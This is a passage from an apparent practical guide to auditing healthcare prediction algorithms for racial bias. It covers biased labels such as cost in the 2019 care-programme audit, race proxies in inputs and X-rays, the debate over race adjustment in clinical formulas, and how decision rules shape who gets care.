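A reason in the last column leads to racial bias if it is more common in one group. The playbook reports that a wrong label causes bias far more often than a model that predicts the right label badly for some groups. This finding comes from its authors' work with dozens of organizations. Those organizations may not be typical, but the finding is reason enough to check every model's label.

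### Compare the scores with the label, then with the goal

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients, who have more trouble getting appointments, and that nobody's costs change from year to year. A model that predicts next year's cost from last year's cost, without using race, will be exactly right for everyone. But a White patient with a predicted cost of $6,000 has two conditions, and a Black patient with the same predicted cost has three. If the cutoff for a care programme is $7,500, White patients qualify with three conditions and Black patients need four.

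The Brookings article *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, by members of the playbook's team, describes a test that would find this error. For each group, the auditor compares the scores with the label and then with the goal. A graph or a simple regression is enough for both comparisons. The auditor needs only the scores and the patients' later outcomes, so a vendor can keep the model's code secret.

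Written as a formula, a score R is unbiased for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. In the example, this holds if Y is cost and fails if Y is the number of chronic conditions.

The auditor can sort patients into ten bands by score and calculate each racial group's average outcome in each band. Results for the highest-scoring patients matter most because they get the extra help, but there may be few of them. If a hospital scores 5,000 patients and 18% of the top 3% are Black, the auditor has only 27 Black patients to judge by. A gap in the same direction across all ten bands is much stronger evidence than a gap in the top band alone.

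The auditor also has to choose how to measure the goal. A measure that depends on access to care as much as the label does will hide the label's bias, so it is safer to use several measures, such as recorded conditions, blood pressure, laboratory results and deaths.

### The 2019 audit of a care-programme algorithm

The best-known use of this test is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the US each year.

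The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, who reported their own race. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare (the US public programme, mainly for people over 65). The researchers had the inputs, the label, the scores and data on the patients' later health, which auditors of commercial software usually lack.

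The inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer left race out. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The table compares patients with similar scores.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
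| Next year's cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm passed the first part of the test, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, with differences of 3% to 4% in the two rows above. It failed the second part because Black patients at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

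Clinical measurements showed the same pattern. Among patients with similar scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia and diabetes. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier studies, gaps of that size are associated with differences in death rates of about 8% and 30%, respectively.

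Obermeyer and colleagues traced the failure to the label, which was health care cost. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are.

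Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. But the extra spending was too small to match the extra illness. Black patients also had slightly higher average scores, so an auditor who looked only at average costs and scores might have wrongly concluded that a cost label favoured them.

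The study does not establish why hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients. Every patient was insured, so lack of insurance cannot be the reason. The researchers mention distrust, doctors' attitudes, and the difficulty poorer patients have in seeing a doctor because of transport, work and child care. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those with Black doctors took up more of the preventive care they were offered. An auditor can reject the label without knowing the cause, but the hospital needs to know it to improve care.

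One hospital's patients might not represent the country, so *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used a nationally representative US survey. Models trained on the survey to predict who would have high medical spending showed the same racial bias.

### Training the model on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method, leaving out race, and changing only the label. The models predicted total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year, respectively. The researchers trained the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of test patients whom each model scored highest.

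| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If a programme filled 1,000 places from the top of the list, training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost would raise the number of Black patients from 141 to 267. The researchers describe the three models as performing similarly, and these two are almost equal on avoidable costs. But the model trained on chronic conditions captured 41% more of the chronic illness and 27% less of the spending than the model trained on total cost, so a hospital has to decide whether it wants to capture more illness or more spending.

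Many accounts of the study quote a much higher figure from the paper's abstract, 46.5%, which came from a simulated swap of patients and not from a trained model. The researchers started with the patients above the 97th percentile of the original algorithm's scores, of whom 17.7% were Black. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the next two patients in line were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The swap used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. The figure measures how large the illness gap was at that cutoff, and a hospital that retrains its model on illness should expect a Black share closer to 26.7%.

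After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the manufacturer's data, inputs and training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

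That is strong evidence that a developer can repair a label with little effort, but weaker evidence that the repair improves patients' care. The study measured success by chronic illness, and the new label included health, so a large improvement was likely from the start. The paper also doesn't report how many more Black patients the new scores would have put into a programme.

### Is cost really the wrong label?

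Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost is a reasonable label for that purpose. Cost was also the industry's standard label. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

The researchers reply that care programmes prevent crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, but also increase spending on primary care and help at home, so total spending does not fall. If savings come from fewer crises, avoidable cost is the better label even for a hospital that cares only about money. In the table above, the model trained on avoidable cost caught 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost.

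Avoidable cost, like total cost, records the care people used. Black patients in the sample had nearly twice as many emergency visits as White patients (0.35 a year against 0.19), probably in part because they saw doctors elsewhere less often. Using avoidable cost as the label therefore raises their scores, whereas total cost lowers them. This may suit a programme that aims to replace emergency care with regular care, but it would mislead a hospital that treated the score as a measure of illness.

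An insurer setting next year's budget does need to predict spending, and the 2019 algorithm would have done that well for both groups. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict cost for its own sake, and suggests that they could correct for unequal care by building fairness into what the model optimizes. A simpler precaution is to keep the budget forecast away from the staff who choose patients for extra help.

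A model that predicts illness, like one that predicts cost, may not identify the patients whom a programme helps most. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of a hospital stay without the programme and 55% with it, while another has a 30% chance without it and 15% with it. The first patient is twice as likely to need a hospital without the programme, but the programme lowers the second patient's risk by three times as many percentage points. No patient's record can show this reduction, because each patient either joins the programme or does not. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the general point that decision-makers care about what would happen under different choices, which recorded labels capture imperfectly at best.

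Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. This doesn't justify using cost as the label, since nobody has shown that the most expensive patients benefit most either. But it does mean that the study shows the algorithm passed over sicker Black patients without showing how much the programme would have helped them.

A hospital can test whether a care program reduces hospital stays for each racial group by assigning places by lottery. If 400 patients qualify for 200 places, it has to turn half of them away anyway, and a lottery makes the two halves comparable. A year later, the auditor compares hospital stays between the two halves within each racial group. With 200 patients on each side, the overall comparison could only just detect a fall in the share of patients hospitalized from 40% to 30%. A comparison within one racial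 group would be less reliable because it includes fewer patients, so the hospital would need several years of lotteries.

Programmes also affect the labels of the patients they help. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists such "intervention effects" among the problems of models that guide decisions. If nurses kept a patient out of hospital last year, a model trained on last year's hospital stays will learn that patients like her need no help. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this in several ways and ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

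### Do diagnosis counts have the same problem?

Recorded diagnoses depend on access to care as well. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses of diabetes from age, race and body mass index. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A clinic that used its scores to choose whom to screen would test too few people from every group and miss the most in those three.

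Missed diagnoses weaken chronic conditions as a label more than they weaken the 2019 audit. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded one, which was 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for white patients. The blood test and blood pressure results support this reading, although they too cover only patients who were measured. But a model trained on recorded conditions would learn from records with those diagnoses missing, so its 26.7% may still be too low.

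Payment can instead raise the number of recorded diagnoses. Insurers and public programmes often pay more for patients with more illness on record, a practice called risk adjustment. In *AI: Show Me the Outcomes* (2026), a podcast from the US health policy organization KFF, Toyin Ajayi, who runs the care company Cityblock Health, estimates that about 60% of investment in health care AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment. If clinics with mostly White patients have better coding software, their patients will have more diagnoses on record without being sicker. An auditor can look for this by comparing diagnosis counts with laboratory results at each clinic.

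Counting conditions also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as kidney failure. In the 2019 sample, 9% of White and 5% of Black patients had an underactive thyroid, while 3% of White and 7% of Black patients had kidney failure. Diabetes with complications affected 2% of White and 7% of Black patients. A label that accounted for severity would therefore probably show a wider gap than the count.

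Every label has at least one of these problems, so the auditor should compare several before recommending one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method called AEquity that compares labels on a small sample, without training a full model for each. The researchers tested it on health care costs with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, half of them Black and half White. They compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. The method can only choose among the labels the developer supplies, so if they all depend on access to care, the one it chooses will too.

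### When cost is the only label in the data

Insurers often have claims but no laboratory results, so they may be unable to train a model to predict anything better than cost. The playbook advises concentrating on the label, because a model with a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes this passage when discussing whether risk models should use race. A later study shows that the inputs can still make the bias larger or smaller.

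In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) question the habit of giving a model every available input. Suppose two women have the same diagnoses, but one received $12,000 of care last year and the other received $6,000. The first woman probably has easier access to specialists and will probably cost more next year too. If she is no more likely to get sicker, including last year's spending in a model trained to predict cost raises her score for a reason unrelated to her health.

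Let Y be illness, Y′ the cost label, X the inputs that the model keeps, and Z a single input that the developer could drop. Suppose that, among patients with the same X, Z rises with Y′ but either falls with Y or has no average relationship with it. Their proof shows that a model trained on Y′ then predicts Y with a smaller average squared error when it leaves Z out. The same is true if the two directions are reversed. The proof assumes that Z enters the score linearly, as in a weighted sum.

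They tried this on the synthetic copy of the 2019 data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost, one from all 150 inputs and the other from only the 128 that described current health, without past spending, age, sex or race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

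Some of this advantage was predictable, because success was measured by future chronic conditions and the smaller model used little except current ones. High spending can also be a sign of severe illness that the diagnosis codes miss, and in that case dropping it would do harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of patients when collecting it for everyone is too expensive. An insurer could use laboratory results from a few thousand people to decide which inputs to drop, even if that is too few to train a model.

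### X-ray grades and missed appointments

Doctors judge knee arthritis partly by a grade that a radiologist gives the X-ray. Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade, which could mean that the extra pain comes from outside the knee or that the grade misses something in it. To test this, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, trained a model to predict the patient's reported pain, instead of the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's scores accounted for 43%. Much of the gap that the grades don't explain therefore seems to come from damage that is visible on the X-ray but left out of the grading scale. A model that predicted the radiologist's grade perfectly would still miss this damage, which could affect who gets a knee replacement if surgeons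 rely on the grade.

Patients' own pain reports are also an imperfect label, because people describe the same pain differently and stress or poor sleep can make it worse. But a knee replacement is supposed to relieve pain, and patients' reports measure that more directly than the radiologist's grade does.

Many clinics use models that flag patients who are likely to miss an appointment, and the playbook lists these among the algorithms a hospital should include in its inventory. Missed appointments are recorded accurately, but whether they are the right thing to predict depends on how the clinic uses the flags. Suppose 30 of 100 Black patients and 20 of 100 White patients miss their appointments, and that 20 of those Black patients and 5 of those White patients have no transport. If the clinic uses the flags to offer free rides, it wants to find the 25 patients without transport, 80% of whom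 are Black. Only 60% of all the patients who miss appointments are Black. A model trained on missed appointments would direct some of the rides to patients who already have transport, leaving fewer for those who need them.

If the clinic uses the same flags to double-book appointments, a missed appointment is the right thing to predict, and the label passes the test. But flagged patients who do come have to wait longer, and more of them are Black. The auditor would have to look for that harm in the decision rule.

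### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer and the researchers planned to use a better label in a future version of the algorithm. Obermeyer told Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products reached patients. His team has since published the playbook, and Brookings reports that organizations across the industry have asked the team for help finding and reducing bias in their algorithms. It is less clear how many vendors have stopped using cost to choose patients. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

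Some newer models predict outcomes other than total cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* describes a model for people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for those on low incomes. Besides cost, it predicts emergency visits and hospital stays for problems that were not emergencies. The researchers compared the model's errors across racial groups and its predicted costs with actual costs for each group. They also repeated the analysis without race as an input, because they suspected that the model would then underestimate the risk of minority patients.

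These checks go further than most developers went before 2019, but for cost they cover only the first part of the test, which compares predicted with actual cost. The 2019 algorithm would have passed that comparison. An auditor would still have to compare the Medicaid model's scores with a measure of the patients' health.

Commercial incentives have changed less. *Is AI Better for Patients?* (2026), from the same KFF series, interviews the chief executive of Optum, a large health services company, about how to put patients first when one company both bears the financial risk of care and builds the AI used to decide who gets it. Such a company has a reason to prefer a label that measures cost.

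*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect its unequal effects, while the federal government narrows its requirements. It therefore puts the responsibility on software buyers and supplies a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses. A buyer should at least ask for the exact definition of the label, including the period it covers and how the developer treated patients who died or changed insurer during it. A patient who dies in February has low costs for the year, and a model trained on her record to predict costs would rate patients like her as healthy. If the vendor refuses to define the label, the hospital can still compare the scores with its own patients' later health, because that comparison does not require knowing the label.

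## Check which inputs stand in for race

Deleting the race field stops a model from using recorded race directly, but other inputs carry some of the same information, and several inputs weakly related to race can together reveal a lot about it.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are Black and half are White. Among the Black patients, 70% live in the east of the city, 60% have public insurance and 65% have no family doctor. Among the White patients, the figures are 30%, 30% and 35%. A patient from the east of the city has a 70% chance of being Black, and each of the other two facts alone gives a chance of about 65%. If all three apply, the chance is about 90%, provided the facts are unrelated within each group. Audits that guess race from names and addresses combine clues in the same way.

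### How a race-blind model passes on a bad label

A training program gives weight to any input that helps the scores match the labels, whatever that input represents. At the hypothetical hospital, the true infection rate is 30% for both Black and White high-risk patients, but missed infections lowered the recorded rates to 18% for Black patients and 24% for White patients. A model that cannot tell the groups apart scores them all at 21%, just above the 20% cutoff.

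Now the developer adds an input for the clinic that referred the patient. Most of the high-risk Black patients come from the east clinic.

| | East clinic | Other clinics |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk Black patients | 150 | 50 |
| High-risk White patients | 50 | 150 |
| Recorded infections | 39 of 200 | 45 of 200 |
| Score | 19.5% | 22.5% |

The east clinic's patients now fall just below the cutoff. The model catches 15 of the 100 infections in Black patients and 45 of the 100 in White patients, so the false-negative rate is 85% for Black patients and 55% for White patients. Without the clinic input, the rate was 40% for both groups.

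With correct labels, the rate would have been 30% at every clinic, and the new input would not have changed anyone's score. Adding the clinic as an input did harm because it let the model pass on an error in the label. An auditor should check the label before the race proxies, because a proxy that is harmless in one model can do harm in another.

### Race in X-rays and in vital signs

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' race from images alone, which doctors cannot do. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

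Researchers have not settled how neural networks identify race from X-rays. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), the signal is spread across the whole image. One team could identify race from only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, with no anatomy visible. Another found that the view, or how the patient was positioned, contributes a lot. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian, attributes most of the effect to how staff take the images and to other non-biological differences. Gichoya and colleagues had ruled out some simple explanations. For example, body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. If the signal is in the grey levels, cropping an image or hiding part of it will not remove the signal.

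Vital signs reveal less about race, but hospital models commonly use them. *Bias in vital signs?* used records from 208 US hospitals to match 844 Black intensive-care patients with 844 White patients of similar age and the same sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Using four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level), the best model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC was also 0.74 for distinguishing Hispanic from Black patients, and 0.67 for Hispanic from White patients.

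The oximeter's error on dark skin, described earlier, explains part of this. Blood pressure also carries some information about race, but the measuring device does not seem to be the reason, because the AUC was 0.64 with an arm cuff and 0.63 with a line in the artery. How often nurses took the readings revealed little (0.57). With only measurements from inside the artery, the AUC was still 0.64, and the researchers could not say why. The severity score they matched on may not mean the same thing for Black and White patients, or doctors may decide differently for the two groups who gets an arterial line. The patients were few and very ill, so the figures may not hold on an ordinary ward.

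### A test in four steps

1. Train a separate model to predict recorded race from the medical model's inputs, and measure its AUC on patients it has not seen. Use a flexible method. In the vital-signs study, a simple weighted sum reached only 0.61 on the data that gave 0.74 with decision trees.
2. Find the inputs responsible. Shuffle one input's values among the patients, or replace it with a better measurement, and see how far the AUC falls.
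3. Retrain the medical model without the suspect inputs, or with altered ones. Then compare the old and new scores of patients who are clinically similar but of different races.
4. Compare each group's errors at the hospital's own cutoff before and after the change.

If a vendor will not let anyone retrain its model, the auditor can still change the suspect input in a copy of the records and rescore the patients. At the invented hospital, changing "east clinic" to another clinic would raise a high-risk patient's score from 19.5% to 22.5%.

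To find clinically similar patients, the auditor should match on age and blood results, provided everyone in the comparison had the blood tests. Last year's spending is a poor variable to match on because it is itself biased.

The last step matters even when the scores hardly differ. At the invented hospital, high-risk Black patients score 20.25% on average and high-risk White patients 21.75%. This 1.5-point gap produces a 30-point gap in missed infections because so many patients score close to the cutoff.

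Real image models show something similar. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. None showed a significant racial gap in AUC at either hospital. But when all groups shared the same cutoff, 107 had a significant racial gap in false alarms at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median gap of 6. Training on racially balanced data did not change the pattern. These gaps do not prove that the models used race, since the groups may have differed in age or type of X-ray.

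### Measuring how much an input reveals

AUC can also miss a stand-in for race in the first step, because it averages over all patients. Suppose only 1% of patients have a certain code, and nearly all of them belong to one small racial group. The code predicts those patients' race almost perfectly but barely raises the AUC, because it is blank for everyone else.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for this, written for lending but usable on any table of inputs. It divides an input's values into regions, such as tenths of the patients in order of blood pressure, and finds the share of a racial group in each region. The input counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

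T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all patients, and B is how many times more common the region's values must be in the group than among everyone else. With B = 3, the threshold is 75% for a group that makes up half the patients and 25% for one that makes up a tenth. A fixed threshold such as 95% would require far stronger evidence for a small group than for a large one.

In Sharma's simulations, an input that revealed group membership in one narrow range of values reached a share of 91%, although its AUC was 0.52 and its correlation with group membership was 0.02. The auditor has to choose B. Narrow regions will produce false alarms by chance, so the test needs confidence intervals.

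The test has a larger weakness for medical use, because it examines one input at a time. With B = 3, the threshold is 75%, so all three facts about the patients in the east of the city would pass, at 70%, 67% and 65%, although together they give 90%. An auditor should use the test to find single values that reveal race, and the race-predicting model to find combinations that do.

Sharma also suggests adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. A second program uses each person's other inputs to shift their value until no range of values stands out as a sign of race. On US census data, education level revealed membership of one racial group, and deleting it lowered the AUC of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting it instead avoided roughly half to nine tenths of that loss, depending on the setting. Adjustment may suit a lender, but a doctor could no longer check an adjusted blood pressure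 against the patient.

For image models, whose inputs are pixels, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested all the inputs together in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They trained simple models to predict race, sex and age from the numbers an image program uses to summarize each X-ray. They then altered those numbers so that no weighted sum of them could recover the three attributes, and measured the diagnostic errors again. The gaps in missed disease between age groups shrank. This method combines the first and last steps of the test, although a more flexible program might still recover the attributes from the altered numbers.

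### What a positive result means

If a model can predict race from the inputs, a medical model could use race too, but the evidence is mixed on whether medical models do. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites work in which models trained to find one disease on chest X-rays held about as much racial information as a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that they learned little or nothing about race from the diagnoses. By contrast, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes programs that used patients' sex and race when detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans.

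An input can reveal race and still give a model medical information it needs. A low oxygen reading is a sign of danger in any patient, so deleting it because it helps to identify Black patients would harm patients of every race. The remedy is a better oximeter. *Bias in vital signs?* concludes that removing vital signs is impossible in practice and suggests using recorded race to audit models instead.

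The auditor can decide which inputs to keep by checking whether each one makes the scores more accurate, using an outcome that does not depend on who got tested or treated. At the invented hospital, tests on a random sample would show the same infection rate at every clinic, so the clinic input adds only error and the developer should drop it. If the sample showed more infections among the east clinic's patients, perhaps because they live in crowded housing, the input would make the scores more accurate, and removing it would lower the scores of people at higher risk.

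### The case for taking race out of formulas

Many medical formulas openly use race as an input. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) reviewed formulas from several specialties and argued that many of their race adjustments steer attention or resources towards White patients. They wrote that race is a poor guide to a person's genes, and that if Black patients have worse results because of poverty or worse care, a formula that adjusts for race treats the effects of injustice as biological.

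Lung function is a clear example. In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that measures the volume of air, and software compares the result with the volume expected for someone of that age, sex and height. For decades the expected volume was lower for Black and Asian people. Suppose two men of the same age and height each blow out 3.0 litres. If the software expects 4.0 litres from the White man and 3.4 from the Black man, they reach 75% and 88% of the expected volume. If results below 80% count as abnormal, only the White man's record will show a lung problem. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warns that the adjustment can hide disease in Black and Asian patients and affect their disability benefits.

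The American Thoracic Society's *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of…* promotes replacing race-adjusted lung-function equations with GLI Global, which uses the same expected volumes for every race. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this change would increase diagnoses of one kind of impairment by 141% among Black people in the US and reduce them by 69% among White people. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, later illness and death about equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to keep the adjustment. A diagnosis can bring treatment or compensation, but it can also rule a person out of an operation or a job.

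Hospitals are slowly changing their formulas. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. The American Medical Association has called for an end to the misuse of race in these tools (Medical Xpress, 2024). But a study cited in the trade magazine For The Record found 48 calculators that use race as an input, only seven of which had a version without it. Even the kidney formula, the best-known case, has changed unevenly across health systems, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026).

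Local coalitions have made uneven progress in removing race from clinical formulas. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four formulas, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) lists spirometry among the four. In New York City, CERCA, the city's coalition to end racism in clinical algorithms, found in an evaluation that one of its three priority formulas had been changed across seven health systems. Eight institutions in the coalition chose to work on lung function, and five of them were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society. The California Health Care Foundation attributes such delays to clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and insurers each controlling part of a formula.

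Changing a formula may not change clinicians' decisions. The New York hospitals that adopted the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean found that clinicians hardly used it, but that race still influenced how they advised women.

### The case for caution

Removing race from a model can make its predictions worse for the patients the change is meant to protect. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 people who had surgery for bowel cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White, 12.5% of Asian, 13.0% of Hispanic and 13.8% of Black patients. The researchers built one model with race and one without. Patients with a predicted risk of recurrence above 5% would get closer follow-up.

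| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False-negative rate, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False-positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False-positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed recurrences about four times as often among Hispanic patients as among White patients. Its scores for Black patients were also badly calibrated, too low for those at high risk and too high for those at low risk. Including race largely corrected this. The overall AUC was 0.75 with or without race.

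The improvement looks smaller in patient counts than in percentages. Multiplying the miss rates by the number of recurrences gives about 34 missed cases with either model. With race included, about ten fewer of those cases were in minority patients and about ten more were in White patients. Among Black patients, the number fell from about six to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Including race would also have led to unnecessary follow-up for more minority patients, and it widened the racial gap in false alarm rates from 6 to 18 percentage points.

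Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against false alarms. At a 5% cutoff, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 false alarms. The model without race had a higher net benefit for White and Black patients, while the model with race had a higher one for Hispanic and Asian patients. Following up every Hispanic patient would have had a higher net benefit than using either model. The researchers conclude that simply omitting race may worsen care for minority patients. Their calibration results and the false-negative rates for Hispanic and Asian patients support that, but the net benefit for Black patients does not. The recurrence labels are another weakness because they come from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, which depend on patients getting care.

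Several formulas that never included race are biased too. For example, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US government, describes organ failure scores that some states planned to use to ration ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. The scores overestimated Black patients' risk of dying. Under one rationing plan, 15.6% of Black patients would have had lower priority than their true risk justified.

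The review also contains evidence on each side of the dispute:

- A lung cancer screening model that includes race would have narrowed a gap. Among 883 people with lung cancer, the 2013 national guidelines would have denied screening to 48% of Black and 35% of White patients. Adding everyone whom the model rated as high-risk brought both figures to 26%.
- A score for allocating donor lungs closed a gap without using race. Before its introduction, 44% of Black and 31% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards the figures were 14% and 13%.

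Tipton and colleagues found 44 studies of ways to reduce bias in medical algorithms, and 24 of them tested removing race. Most of those 24 were about the kidney formula, and only two were about lung function. Only one of the 44 was a randomised trial, and 26 compared models or simulated their effects, so the evidence is mostly about what a formula would recommend, with little on whether patients became healthier.

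### Deciding case by case

Vyas and colleagues suggest asking whether good evidence supports a race adjustment, whether a plausible cause explains it, and whether using it would reduce or increase inequity. Khor and colleagues add that including race can be appropriate if outcomes differ by race and other clinical facts cannot replace it. An auditor can apply these criteria to a particular model.

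1. *What does race stand for here, and can staff measure that instead?* UTICalc, which estimates the chance of a urinary infection in young children, once included race. Its developers replaced it with earlier infections and the length of the fever, and the calculator remained about as accurate. For an oximeter error, the better measure is skin tone. For lung volume it might be sitting height or past exposure to polluted air.
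2. *Does the racial difference appear in an outcome that does not depend on access to care?* If race improves only the prediction of cost or of doctors' diagnoses, adding it teaches the model the unequal care more precisely.
3. *Who gains and who loses at the cutoff?* The old lung-function adjustment took diagnoses away from Black patients. In the family-history study, including race would have offered more of them screening.
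4. *Does the benefit hold up in new patients, with enough cases in each group?* Five missed recurrences instead of six is not a reason to change a formula.
5. *What happens to patients whose race is missing, wrong or mixed?* A formula with boxes for "Black" and "White" has no correct setting for a woman with one Black and one White parent, and staff should not have to guess.

By these standards, the old race adjustment for lung function should be dropped, because equations without race predict health about as well and nobody has shown that the lower expected volumes are harmless. The recurrence model is harder to judge. Including race improved its calibration but mostly shifted the missed cases from some groups of patients to others, and the study does not show why cancer returned more often in minority patients. A hospital could use the race-adjusted version while it looks for the cause,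 such as delays in chemotherapy. It could also lower the cutoff for everyone, which would lead to more unnecessary scans.

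## Check the rule that turns a score into care

The care a patient gets depends on both the score and the decision rule, which includes what happens if staff do nothing. If two hospitals use the same model, with the same racial error in its scores, the error can cause many Black patients to miss treatment at one hospital and none at the other.

### Draw the rule and count patients at each step

The auditor draws the rule as a chart, from the moment the software produces a score to the moment the patient gets care. The staff who work with the scores should check the chart, because a written policy may leave out steps, such as a nurse who can only enrol patients who answer the phone. The chart has to answer these questions:

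- Which patients get a score, and when?
- What is the cutoff, and who chose it?
- If more patients pass the cutoff than there are places, who goes first?
- Who can overrule the score, and in which direction?
- What happens to a flagged patient if nobody acts?

The default determines what happens to flagged patients when their doctor is too busy to review them. These patients get into a programme if everyone flagged joins unless a doctor removes them, but they stay out if joining requires a doctor's referral. Requiring a referral therefore does more harm to whichever racial group has the busier doctors.

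The auditor then counts how many patients of each race get through each step. The invented hospital's model flags 60 of the 100 infected patients in each group.

| Infected patients who reach each step | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have an infection | 100 | 100 |
| Set off an alert | 60 | 60 |
| See a nurse because of the alert | 48 | 54 |
| Have a doctor who agrees with the alert | 36 | 46 |
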